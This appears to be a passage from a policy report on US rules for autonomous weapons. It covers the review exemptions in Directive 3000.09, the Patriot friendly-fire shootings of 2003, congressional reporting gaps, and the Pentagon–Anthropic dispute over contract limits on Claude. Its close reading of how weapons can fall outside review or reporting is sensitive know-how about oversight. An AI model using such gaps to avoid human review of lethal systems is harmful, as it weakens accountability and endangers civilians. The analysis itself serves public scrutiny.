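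This arrangement would be awkward for DAWG, because the two senior civilians who worked with its director also have a say in these decisions. Stephen Feinberg can grant waivers as deputy secretary, and Emil Michael has a vote before development through his research and engineering post. Their knowledge of the programme would help them review it, but they would be judging weapons whose quick delivery they had helped to promote.

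The organisation that owns a weapon must submit it to those officials if the rules require a review, so SOCOM makes the first judgment about whether its own weapons need one. If SOCOM or a service asks, the working group, which includes Pentagon lawyers and testers, advises on whether a weapon needs review. Under the Directive, Pentagon buying rules should require a written record whenever officials decide that a weapon is exempt, once before development and once before fielding. An inspector could use that record to check the decision later, but the Directive does not make it public. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for more clarity about which person or agency decides when a review is necessary.

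### Weapons that do not need senior review

The Directive exempts four groups of weapons:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that attack materiel, meaning equipment, in order to defend an installation with people in it, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people aboard, against "time-critical or saturation attacks";
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that attack materiel in order to defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations;
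- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, which might include a microwave device that stalls a boat's engine.

All four still need ordinary approval, testing and a legal review. A weapon that fits one of them escapes only the senior officials.

The second exemption makes sense because a person could not study and approve 40 separate shots in time if 40 drones approached a base at once. Ships have relied on automatic guns against missiles for decades. The third exemption, which was not in the 2012 version, is looser because it has no condition about speed or numbers. SOCOM could, for example, send surveillance drones along a hostile coast with loitering munitions that attack any air defence radar that switches on. The munitions would be defending uncrewed vehicles, and a radar is equipment, although soldiers may be sitting beside it. As long as an operator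 could call off the attack, the wording arguably exempts the munitions. Pentagon lawyers might reject that reading, but the text does not clearly rule it out.

"Materiel" is also a broad term. The Directive uses the definition in the Pentagon's military dictionary, which covers equipment of every kind and makes no exception for vehicles with people inside. The condition probably stops an exempt weapon from selecting soldiers on foot, but probably not from selecting a crewed aircraft.

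### Taking Roadrunner-M through the questions

Whether Roadrunner-M is exempt depends first on whether an operator selects every target. The pilot did in the Nevada demonstration, so a Roadrunner-M that works only that way is exempt.

If Anduril added a mode in which software selects targets during a mass attack, the weapon would count as autonomous. It might still qualify for the second exemption, provided the operator could halt an engagement in time. The weapon's ability to turn back helps, but only if it receives the order. If jamming cut the radio link and the software continued the engagement, the weapon would be hard to call operator-supervised.

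Attack drones would usually meet the rule's requirement for targets, since they are equipment with nobody aboard. Whether the interceptor meets the rest of the rule depends on what it is defending.

| Use of a supervised Roadrunner-M that selects its own targets | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Protects a staffed base from a mass drone attack | Probably not |
| Does the same from a launch box some miles outside the base | Probably not, because the exemption includes networked defence |
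| Protects a destroyer and its crew from a mass drone attack | Probably not |
| Protects an uncrewed boat on operations | Probably not |
| Protects a special operations team moving on foot | Probably yes, because the team is neither an installation nor a vehicle |
| Patrols far from any base and hunts for drones | Probably yes |

On this reading, an autonomous Roadrunner-M could be exempt from senior review in the uses the military is most likely to want it for. The table is an inference from the text and does not show that such a mode exists or how SOCOM classified the weapon. A government lawyer might also put some of the uses in a different row. For instance, a single drone detected half an hour away may not count as a time-critical attack.

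The two uses that would need review are closer to special operations than to ordinary base defence. A unit might receive the interceptor to guard a camp and later want to take it on patrol. Under the Directive, combatant commanders need specific approval to use or modify weapons in ways that fall outside the exemptions, so the unit should wait for that approval. Whether it does depends largely on whether someone in its chain of command notices that the new mission falls under a different rule.

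### What happened with Patriot in 2003

In the first weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American batteries of the Patriot air defence system, a defensive weapon of this kind, shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed the pilot. *Patriot Wars*, a study by the Center for a New American Security, attributes the shootings to "a complex mix of human and machine failures".

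British investigators found that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery was operating without its full communications equipment, which made it harder to check the track against a wider picture of the airspace. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they followed their rules and fired. In the second case, the system misclassified the Navy jet as a ballistic missile.

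The Pentagon's investigation also found that the automated functions were contributing factors, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. The Army had sent the batteries to Iraq expecting heavy missile attacks, in which crews would have to let the system act quickly and trust its information. But Iraq fired few missiles and many allied aircraft were in the air, so a setting suited to heavy missile attacks was dangerous.

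The Directive did not exist in 2003, but its exemption from senior review would cover a Patriot battery guarding a base. The crew supervises the battery, missile attacks are time-critical, and an aircraft counts as equipment even with two people aboard. A new weapon of the same type could go into service today without that review.

The Tornado case also weakens the idea that a human decision is enough. A person decided to fire, based on a wrong label and with almost no time to question it. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a similar error without any automation. In 2009, during a long firefight in Afghanistan, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated the same enemy position to Ramos's Ranger platoon. Ramos authorised the shot, and it wounded two Rangers. Ramos argues that people should keep the decision to kill in ground combat, but accepts that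 autonomous weapons may work in "structured airspace", where, in Ramos's view, telling objects apart is straightforward. But the Patriot system was operating in airspace when it mistook a returning bomber for a missile.

Senior review might have helped, because the three officials must verify before development that the design and planned use account for risks to non-targets. A good reviewer would want to know what the weapon does when a friendly aircraft's signal fails. Ordinary testers also have to consider unintended engagements, but they may work for the organisation that wants the weapon. Still, no review in Washington would have foreseen that one battery would go to war without its full set of radios. People can also be hurt or killed if a slow review leaves a base with nothing to fire at incoming drones. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the exemption for weapons that attack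 only uncrewed targets and require review if a weapon can also select crewed aircraft. Under that rule, an autonomous Roadrunner-M would need review if its software could select crewed aircraft.

### Faster approvals and a smaller testing office

According to *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), a Pentagon memo published on 2 October 2026 tells officials to treat slow approval of counter-drone systems as an operational risk. It tells them to reuse earlier approvals and test data for comparable decisions, and allows them to grant interim or conditional approval when tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable. If an official does not act within 30 days, the requester notifies the defense secretary's office. The services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

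Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance on 5 November. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that it instructs officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone organisation. Legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. The correction also removed a line that would have had a deputy general counsel help coordinate a fielding review. The removal may only be a correction to reporting lines, and the Pentagon did not immediately explain it.

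Nothing in these accounts suggests that the memos override Directive 3000.09, but the memos do change the incentives of the people who handle exempt weapons. An official who refuses a request must explain why in writing to an organisation whose job is to get counter-drone weapons into use. Reusing test data saves months if the circumstances are the same, but a Patriot's good performance against missiles over an empty range does not show how it would perform in crowded airspace. The memo's reference to the same "use case" should prevent officials from reusing data across such different conditions if they interpret it strictly.

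The Pentagon now has fewer independent testers. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to judge whether weapons work in realistic conditions, separately from the services that buy them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff, and to end its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated others' work.

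Under the Directive, this office oversees the standards for realistic testing, sits on the working group and directs much of the retesting after a weapon's first operational tests. But it evaluates only weapons under its oversight, and it approves test plans only for the largest programmes and others assigned to it. Most small SOCOM drones cost far too little to qualify automatically, so the command would probably have tested them itself even before the cuts. The loss of staff is more likely to matter after that testing, when software updates arrive every few weeks and someone has to decide which of them need new tests. No public evidence links the cuts to inadequate testing of any particular weapon.

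### The rewrite that Trump ordered

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the Directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and required a review every year after that. As of early December, the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the update without releasing it.

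NSPM-11 gives only a rough idea of what the new version should contain. The update must follow the memorandum's general policy, which calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for rigorous testing. The policy also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action as needed. A strict reading could make the rules tighter than they are now, since nobody can monitor or correct a fully autonomous drone that is out of radio contact. Under a looser reading, it would be enough for engineers to fix the software after a bad strike. The memorandum also orders a classified annex for sensitive issues, so the public may not see all the guidance even if the Pentagon releases a new directive.

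Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week after the order, concerned that a rapid rewrite could endanger American troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Gallego had received no reply when NOTUS published its article. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, was more worried about outdated rules and told NOTUS that a policy on this technology could be obsolete within six months. An annual review would help keep the policy current, but it would also give officials a chance to loosen the rules every year.

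Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less alarmed than Gallego. He told NOTUS that the military has its own reasons to want reliable weapons, and that Congress could put the human role in decisions about force into law. His point about reliability is fair for weapons that might hit their own side, as Patriot did, but it is less reassuring for civilians in places where special operations forces do not admit to being, because the military may face few consequences there for a mistake that nobody can trace. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that NSPM-11 leaves accountability with the military chain of command, not outside regulators.

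### Whether targeting software is part of the weapon

The rewrite has also reopened the question of what counts as an autonomous weapon. AI models can now sift large amounts of data and help troops identify likely targets, as NOTUS reports they did in the war on Iran. The Directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so a program that only recommends targets to a person seems to fall outside it, however influential its recommendations are.

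*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes a broader definition of autonomous weapons. It would include any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether inside a munition or in the software that commands one. The Directive would then cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. In support, CSIS cites NSPM-11, which treats AI as a stack of connected technologies and places accountability at every level of command.

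Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published on the law and security site Just Security, agrees that the lack of a shared definition of "autonomous weapons" is a serious gap. Tan would tighten the existing definitions and keep the basic structure.

The valley drone helps show how much of this disagreement is about wording. Suppose software in the team's tent picks a launcher and sends its position to a simple drone, which flies there and explodes. On its own, the drone looks semi-autonomous. But under the Directive, an operator must select a semi-autonomous weapon's targets, and an operator is defined as a person, so the software's choice does not count. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as a weapon plus the related equipment it needs, which could easily include the computer in the tent. On that reading, the present text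 already covers CSIS's clearest case and a sentence confirming it would be enough, which favours Tan's position.

CSIS has the better argument where a person remains involved but does very little. If software proposes 60 targets an hour and an officer approves each after a few seconds, the officer is still selecting the targets under the Directive, so the weapon is semi-autonomous. The Directive would require the drone to work reliably, but its tests might not cover the software that found the targets. However, a rule covering everything that can lead to a kill might also include software for maps, weather or fuel deliveries, and three senior officials could not review all of it. The Pentagon could apply the Directive's testing rules to software that recommends targets and reserve senior review for systems that can strike without a person's approval.

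### What is known about completed reviews

The Pentagon has not publicly identified any weapon that has passed senior review. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service wrote that "no weapon system is known to have gone through" the process, which Human Rights Watch quoted in 2023. When campaigners and researchers asked about this at a briefing in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (October 2023) found that officials repeatedly refused to say which weapons had been through the process, were in it or would need it. The Pentagon seems not to have identified any since.

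The silence has several possible explanations. Perhaps every American weapon in service is semi-autonomous or fits another exemption, so the senior officials have had little to review. They may have approved or rejected weapons in secret, or the deputy secretary may have granted waivers. SOCOM or a service may also have wrongly decided that a weapon was exempt, without anyone outside the organisation noticing. Outsiders cannot tell whether the procedure is working out of public view or whether officials seldom use it.

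The Pentagon has good reasons not to discuss some individual reviews. Knowing whether a drone can select its own targets could help an enemy decide whether to build decoys for it or concentrate on jamming its radio. These reasons do not apply to totals. The Pentagon could publish how many weapons it reviewed, approved, rejected and exempted each year without naming any of them.

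## What Congress is told about autonomous and secret weapons

Members of Congress should know more about these reviews than the public does. In three successive National Defense Authorization Acts, the yearly laws that set defence policy, Congress ordered the defense secretary to report changes to Directive 3000.09, the results of senior reviews and any waivers. Older laws require reports on special access programs and certain secret operations. Most of these reports go to the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of the House and Senate, known together as the congressional defense committees. The details of the most secret programmes go to at most twelve people.

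### The reporting duties

| Subject | Who hears | What they hear | When | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to Directive 3000.09 (2024 act, section 251) | The four committees | The change and the reasons for it | Within 30 days | Notice or briefing |
| Lethal autonomous weapons (2025 act, section 1066) | The four committees | Weapons approved, waived, under review or not approved | By 31 December each year, until the end of 2029 | Unclassified; classified annex allowed |
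| Waivers under the Directive (10 U.S.C. 130g, from the 2026 act) | The four committees | The reason, the weapon and the expected duration | Within 30 days | Unclassified; classified annex allowed |
| Start of a special access program (10 U.S.C. 119) | The four committees and two subcommittees | Notice of the program | 30 days before it starts | Not specified |
| Special access programs, yearly (10 U.S.C. 119) | The four committees and two subcommittees | Purpose, milestones and costs; reasons for new programs | 1 February and 1 March, if the duty still applies | Not specified |
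| Waived special access programs (10 U.S.C. 119) | The leaders of those six panels | What the yearly reports leave out, and why | Not specified | Not specified |
| Sensitive military operations (10 U.S.C. 130f) | The four committees | Notice of the operation | Within 48 hours afterwards | Written |

The Congressional Research Service describes the first duty as a notification, while *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) calls it a briefing. Either way, the committees should know what happened to the rewrite that President Trump ordered. If the Pentagon issued a new directive on the 3 September deadline, it had to tell them by 3 October, even if it told no one else.

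Section 1066 of the 2025 act, *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, calls for a broader yearly report with four lists: weapons that senior officials have approved for use, those that received a waiver, those still under review and those that officials did not approve. The first report was to go back as far as the secretary considered relevant, and each later one covers only the time since the previous report.

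A weapon can legally be missing from all four lists. An autonomous weapon that is exempt from senior review, such as a supervised one defending a staffed base, needs neither a senior approval nor a waiver, so the original lists did not cover it. U.S. Congress' *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, section 1061 of the 2026 act, narrowed this gap by adding legal reviews. Every weapon needs a legal review, so an exempt weapon should now appear while lawyers are studying it, or if they reject it. If they clear it, it drops off the lists, because the list of approvals still covers only decisions by senior officials.

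Section 1066 also does not define "lethal", a word that does not appear in the Directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system. The Pentagon could therefore argue that an interceptor built to destroy drones does not belong on the lists. The report is meant to cover "approval and deployment", but none of the lists has to include where a weapon has been sent or whether anyone has used it.

Under the U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for waivers issued under Department of Defense guidance*, the secretary has 30 days to send Congress a separate notice of a waiver, so a unit could use a weapon for four weeks before Congress heard that the weapon had skipped senior review. The notice must give the waiver's expected duration, but Basumallik and colleagues point out that officials need not send a second notice if they extend the waiver, and that later yearly reports might not mention a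 waiver from an earlier year. They recommend that the Pentagon update Congress whenever it extends a waiver, and regularly on waivers with no end date.

### Secret programmes and secret operations

The Pentagon may not start a special access program until 30 days after the defence committees receive notice. The U.S. Code also requires the defence secretary to send them two annual reports. One explains why each new program needs special protection, and the other gives every program's description, milestones, past costs and estimated future costs.

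The secretary can leave information out of these reports, case by case, after deciding that including it would harm national security. The secretary then gives the missing information and the justification to the chair and senior minority member of each of the four committees and the two defence appropriations subcommittees, at most twelve people in all.

On a plain reading, this power covers the reports but not the 30-day notice, so ordinary committee members should learn that a waived program is about to start. But the law does not specify what the notice must contain, and the notice might give little more than a code name.

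It is also unclear whether the yearly reports are still required. According to an editorial note in the U.S. Code, an earlier law ended the requirement at the end of 2021. The U.S. Code's *Special access programs* still contained the 1 March deadline in a copy checked for updates in August 2026, but this is weak evidence that the requirement survives, because an expired duty can stay in the text. If the reports did lapse, the duty to inform the twelve leaders is also less clear, because it consists of giving them what the reports omit. The note does not affect the 30-day notice.

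A separate law requires the secretary to notify the four committees in writing within 48 hours of a "sensitive military operation". The U.S. Code defines this as a lethal or capture operation that targets specific individuals, an operation in self-defence or in defence of foreign partners, or an operation to free someone from hostile foreign forces. Until 2021 the definition excluded operations in Afghanistan, Syria and Iraq. The law does not require the notice to name the weapon, but the secretary must periodically brief the committees on the people and equipment assigned to such operations.

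A drone strike on a named militant leader clearly meets the definition, but sending a drone to destroy any rocket launcher on a certain road may not, because nobody has singled out a person. Letting software choose the target could therefore put a strike outside the definition, unless the team was defending itself or a partner.

### A secret drone under a waiver

Suppose a company develops the fully autonomous version of the valley drone with its own money, and SOCOM buys it under a waived special access program. The secretary notifies the defence committees on 1 March 2027, so the program can start on 31 March. The twelve leaders should learn the program's purpose and cost. Other committee members may know only that it exists, and the rest of Congress votes on a budget in which the program's funding is hidden. The contract is classified, so there is no announcement or database entry.

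On 1 June 2028 the deputy secretary waives senior review because a team needs the drone urgently. The committees must receive notice of the waiver by 1 July, but two laws conflict over who may see the details. The law on waivers entitles all four committees to a description of the weapon and makes no exception for secret programmes. The law on special access programs lets the secretary confine details to the leaders. The Pentagon might try to satisfy both with one vague unclassified sentence and a classified annex that only the leaders may read. Neither law settles whether that would be enough.

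Another provision of the U.S. Code strengthens the other members' position by barring the secretary from limiting the committees' access to new classified programmes within their jurisdiction, including special access programs. However, members must still know enough to ask for that access.

The team takes the drone abroad, and on 10 June the drone destroys a launcher and kills four people standing nearby. If the Pentagon treats the strike as a sensitive military operation, the committees hear of it by 12 June. The notice that the drone's senior review was waived is not due for almost three more weeks, so they could learn of the deaths first. If the Pentagon decides that the team was attacking a vehicle and no particular person, and was not defending anyone, this law requires no notice of the strike.

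By 31 December 2028, the yearly list of waivers should include the drone and the date of its waiver, though the secretary could put that entry in the classified annex. The unclassified part also goes to the committees, and section 1066 does not require anyone to publish it. The public might learn nothing, or at best see the drone's name and waiver date more than six months after the strike.

### What has reached Congress

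The first yearly report on lethal autonomous weapons was due on 31 December 2025. It is unclear whether the Pentagon delivered it, and there is no sign that anyone has published it, although DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* described the unclassified format in December 2024 as notable for public transparency. The Congressional Research Service updated its primer almost three months after the deadline and described the reporting requirement without mentioning a delivered report. It still wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing such weapons.

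It is also unclear whether the committees have received any waiver notices. The Pentagon may have issued no waivers since the law took effect, or the committees may have received notices without making them public. The second yearly report is due on 31 December 2026.

Senators can also ask for information directly. In the letter of 12 June 2026 about the rewrite of the Directive, Senator Gallego's office (2026) asked Hegseth six questions and requested answers by 26 June. The last was whether DAWG has "dedicated personnel" to work on preventing and responding to civilian harm as it develops, tests and fields weapons. Such staff could make a difference before any strike, for example by questioning how wide an area a drone may search or what it does when it loses its radio link. No report required by law would show whether DAWG employs them.

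Gallego also raised a risk to American bases abroad. An enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting local civilians so that the host country would restrict or expel American forces. He asked whether the Pentagon briefs allies when it fields autonomous weapons on their territory or moves them through it. He had received no reply when NOTUS reported on the letter. Unlike a reporting law, a letter from one senator does not legally require the Pentagon to respond.

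### The case for and against closed-door reporting

Even complete and punctual reports would mostly stay secret, for good reasons. The members of Congress who receive them help decide the defence budget, so if they dislike a waiver, they can put pressure on the programme through its funding without telling an enemy which drones can select their own targets. A closed session also lets officials discuss test failures that they would never describe in public. An official who will have to justify a waiver to Congress within 30 days also has a reason to consider carefully whether to request one.

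But a senator who learns in a closed session that a drone hit the wrong lorry cannot tell voters about it, or ask an independent engineer whether the Pentagon's explanation makes sense. To stop a waived program, the leaders who know about it may need the votes of colleagues who do not know what it is. These leaders also have less control over funds that come through reconciliation, which is how the Pentagon wanted to get most of DAWG's budget.

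Members also depend on the Pentagon to categorize its weapons correctly. If SOCOM wrongly treats an autonomous drone as semi-autonomous, the drone will not appear on any list, and nobody in Congress will have a reason to ask about it. SOCOM's civilian supervisors in the Pentagon face a similar problem. Closed reporting is therefore a reasonable check on waivers and approvals that officials have recorded, but a poor way to find a weapon that should have been reviewed and was not.

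### The Senate committee's rules

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went beyond reporting and put rules for autonomous weapons into its draft of the 2027 defence act. Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, and Chris Coons, who holds the same position on the defence appropriations subcommittee, had introduced most of the text two days before the committee finished its draft, and the Republican majority accepted it. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, lists its main requirements:

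- Operators must be able to supervise the weapon, intervene and end an engagement, with a fail-safe that gives them manual control.
- The weapon must send its controllers enough data to monitor it, and someone must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.
- The Pentagon must keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- The Directive's review process would become law, with more specific requirements for testing.

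The draft also incorporates much of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly wanted to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Other Democrats offered rival bills, including Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would set design and safety requirements.

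The records could be the most useful part, because a log of the weapon's targeting could show whether a person or software chose the target, even when the wreck does not. The log would help Congress only if the committees could see it.

The requirements for supervision are harder to interpret. A strict reading would rule out the fully autonomous valley drone, because nobody can call it back. Yet Liang writes that the draft largely endorses the Pentagon's adoption of lethal autonomous weapons and urges it to "maximize uses" of the technology. Perhaps a drone would comply if operators could stop it whenever the radio link worked. Basumallik and colleagues note that the draft does not directly address the Directive's waiver, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still grant one.

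The draft also relies on the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation for testing. That office is shrinking, and the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

The House's lighter draft would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and would require procedures to identify the commanders or operators who authorise, supervise and end each use of force. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both bills as partly an attempt to check the Pentagon's power over policy. The House version would let the Pentagon write most of the rules, while the Senate committee's would set minimum standards that a new defense secretary could not remove by issuing a memo.

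By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate text was still the committee's version, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. A newer text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. It refers to a joint explanatory statement, which suggests that negotiators from both chambers had agreed on the text. Its titles on procurement and research include sections on standards for autonomous defences against small drones, the autonomy of uncrewed boats and the testing office, but no heading in those titles refers to general rules for autonomous weapons. The Senate committee's rules could still be in a later title, where Congress put the reporting duties in the 2025 and 2026 acts, or the negotiators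 may have dropped them.

### A minimum of five seconds

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group behind *Hands on the Trigger*, wants Congress to require by law that a person have at least five seconds to make a decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, as long as they notified Congress. Defensive weapons that must respond without delay would be exempt.

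ARI bases its five-second figure on research into how quickly people make sense of a situation. People need at least about three seconds to understand enough to act sensibly, and more time helps until about seven seconds, after which it adds little. Some of this evidence comes from a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, and reading a road is a different task from distinguishing a launcher from a lorry on a video feed. ARI also argues that an operator cannot process and override a recommendation when the whole engagement lasts ten seconds or less. By that standard five seconds is too short, and ARI calls it a lower bound.

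The rule would still have advantages. A five-second wait would matter little when a drone can circle for an hour. Compliance would also be easy to check, because inspectors could use a log to see how much time an operator had. They have no comparable way to measure "appropriate levels of human judgment".

The exceptions might weaken it considerably. If the valley drone has no link to an operator, nobody can have five seconds to decide, so a commander would have to waive the rule before using it. ARI intends this: it wants human approval to be normal and full autonomy to be an exception that someone has to justify. But the commander who wants to use the drone could also grant the waiver, whereas only the deputy secretary can waive senior review. If commanders granted waivers routinely, Congress would receive many notices, but the drones would be used as before.

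A few seconds also do not guarantee judgment, since an officer who spent five seconds on each target could approve 720 in an hour without breaking the rule. ARI acknowledges that operators also need training, a display that shows the basis for the software's recommendation, and superiors who expect them to question it. It also proposes that the Pentagon certify AI systems before awarding a contract, using a document that lists the training data, known failures and unsuitable uses. That document could give Congress more useful information about a weapon than the current lists of approvals and waivers.

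ARI's account of the second Patriot shooting in 2003 illustrates the problem. After the loss of the British Tornado, the Army kept launchers on standby so that a crew would have to take a deliberate step before firing. The officer in charge then ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare, and the system automatically fired on the Navy jet. The officer either did not know this would happen or forgot. A five-second pause might have given someone a chance to stop the missile, but ARI's exemption for time-critical defences would probably have covered the Patriot.

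## The Pentagon and Anthropic: can a supplier limit the use of its AI in weapons?

A supplier can write its own rules for autonomous weapons into a contract without waiting for Congress to set them. The AI company Anthropic did this with Claude, a large language model, which is software trained on vast amounts of text to answer questions, analyse documents and carry out tasks on a computer. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop both limits. The company refused, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a risk to the military's supply chain.

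### From a contract clause to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the fullest account of what followed, describes good relations for most of the next two years. Both limits were already in place when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

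That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. It was hard to reconcile calling Claude a danger to national security with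 compelling its supply because it was essential to national security.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence.

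The formal justification came afterwards. On 2 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, wrote a four-page memo calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, which sent the dispute to two courts.

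| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Struck down the designation on 27 August 2026 | Upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026 |
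| Position in late November | Designation blocked | Designation in force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it. Michael's memo had warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour mid-operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government did not answer that evidence. Its lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

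The Washington court accepted the argument about future versions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old ones. It considered the company's intentions irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views.

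The wording of the 2018 law gives the majority some support, because it refers to any person, while the older law requires an adversary. But almost every software company changes how its products behave through updates, so the majority's reading could cover many suppliers. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was aimed at deceptive acts such as sabotage, not at a company that openly enforces its own terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and being labelled a threat. In its petition for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

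Anthropic filed that petition on 13 October. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Meanwhile the Pentagon has replaced Claude. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the last classified work was about to move. The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products by early October, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a South Korean article based on BBC reporting. The Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but was late because so many systems contained Claude.

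### What other companies accepted

Less is known publicly about other companies' terms. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that the Pentagon also asked other AI companies to allow all lawful purposes. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems. The Pentagon later expanded its work with all three. Hegseth's January memo covers every AI contract, so these companies have presumably accepted some version of "any lawful use", though the wording may differ from one contract to another.

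OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement at about the time of the ban on Anthropic. Judge Lin's order describes the agreement's terms only through a leaked memo, in which Amodei told his staff that a "safety layer" in the agreement was "safety theater". Amodei had just lost a customer to a rival, so his remark is weak evidence about how well the layer works. If the layer exists, a company can accept "any lawful use" in its contract and still keep some technical safeguards.

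### How a supplier's limits work in secret

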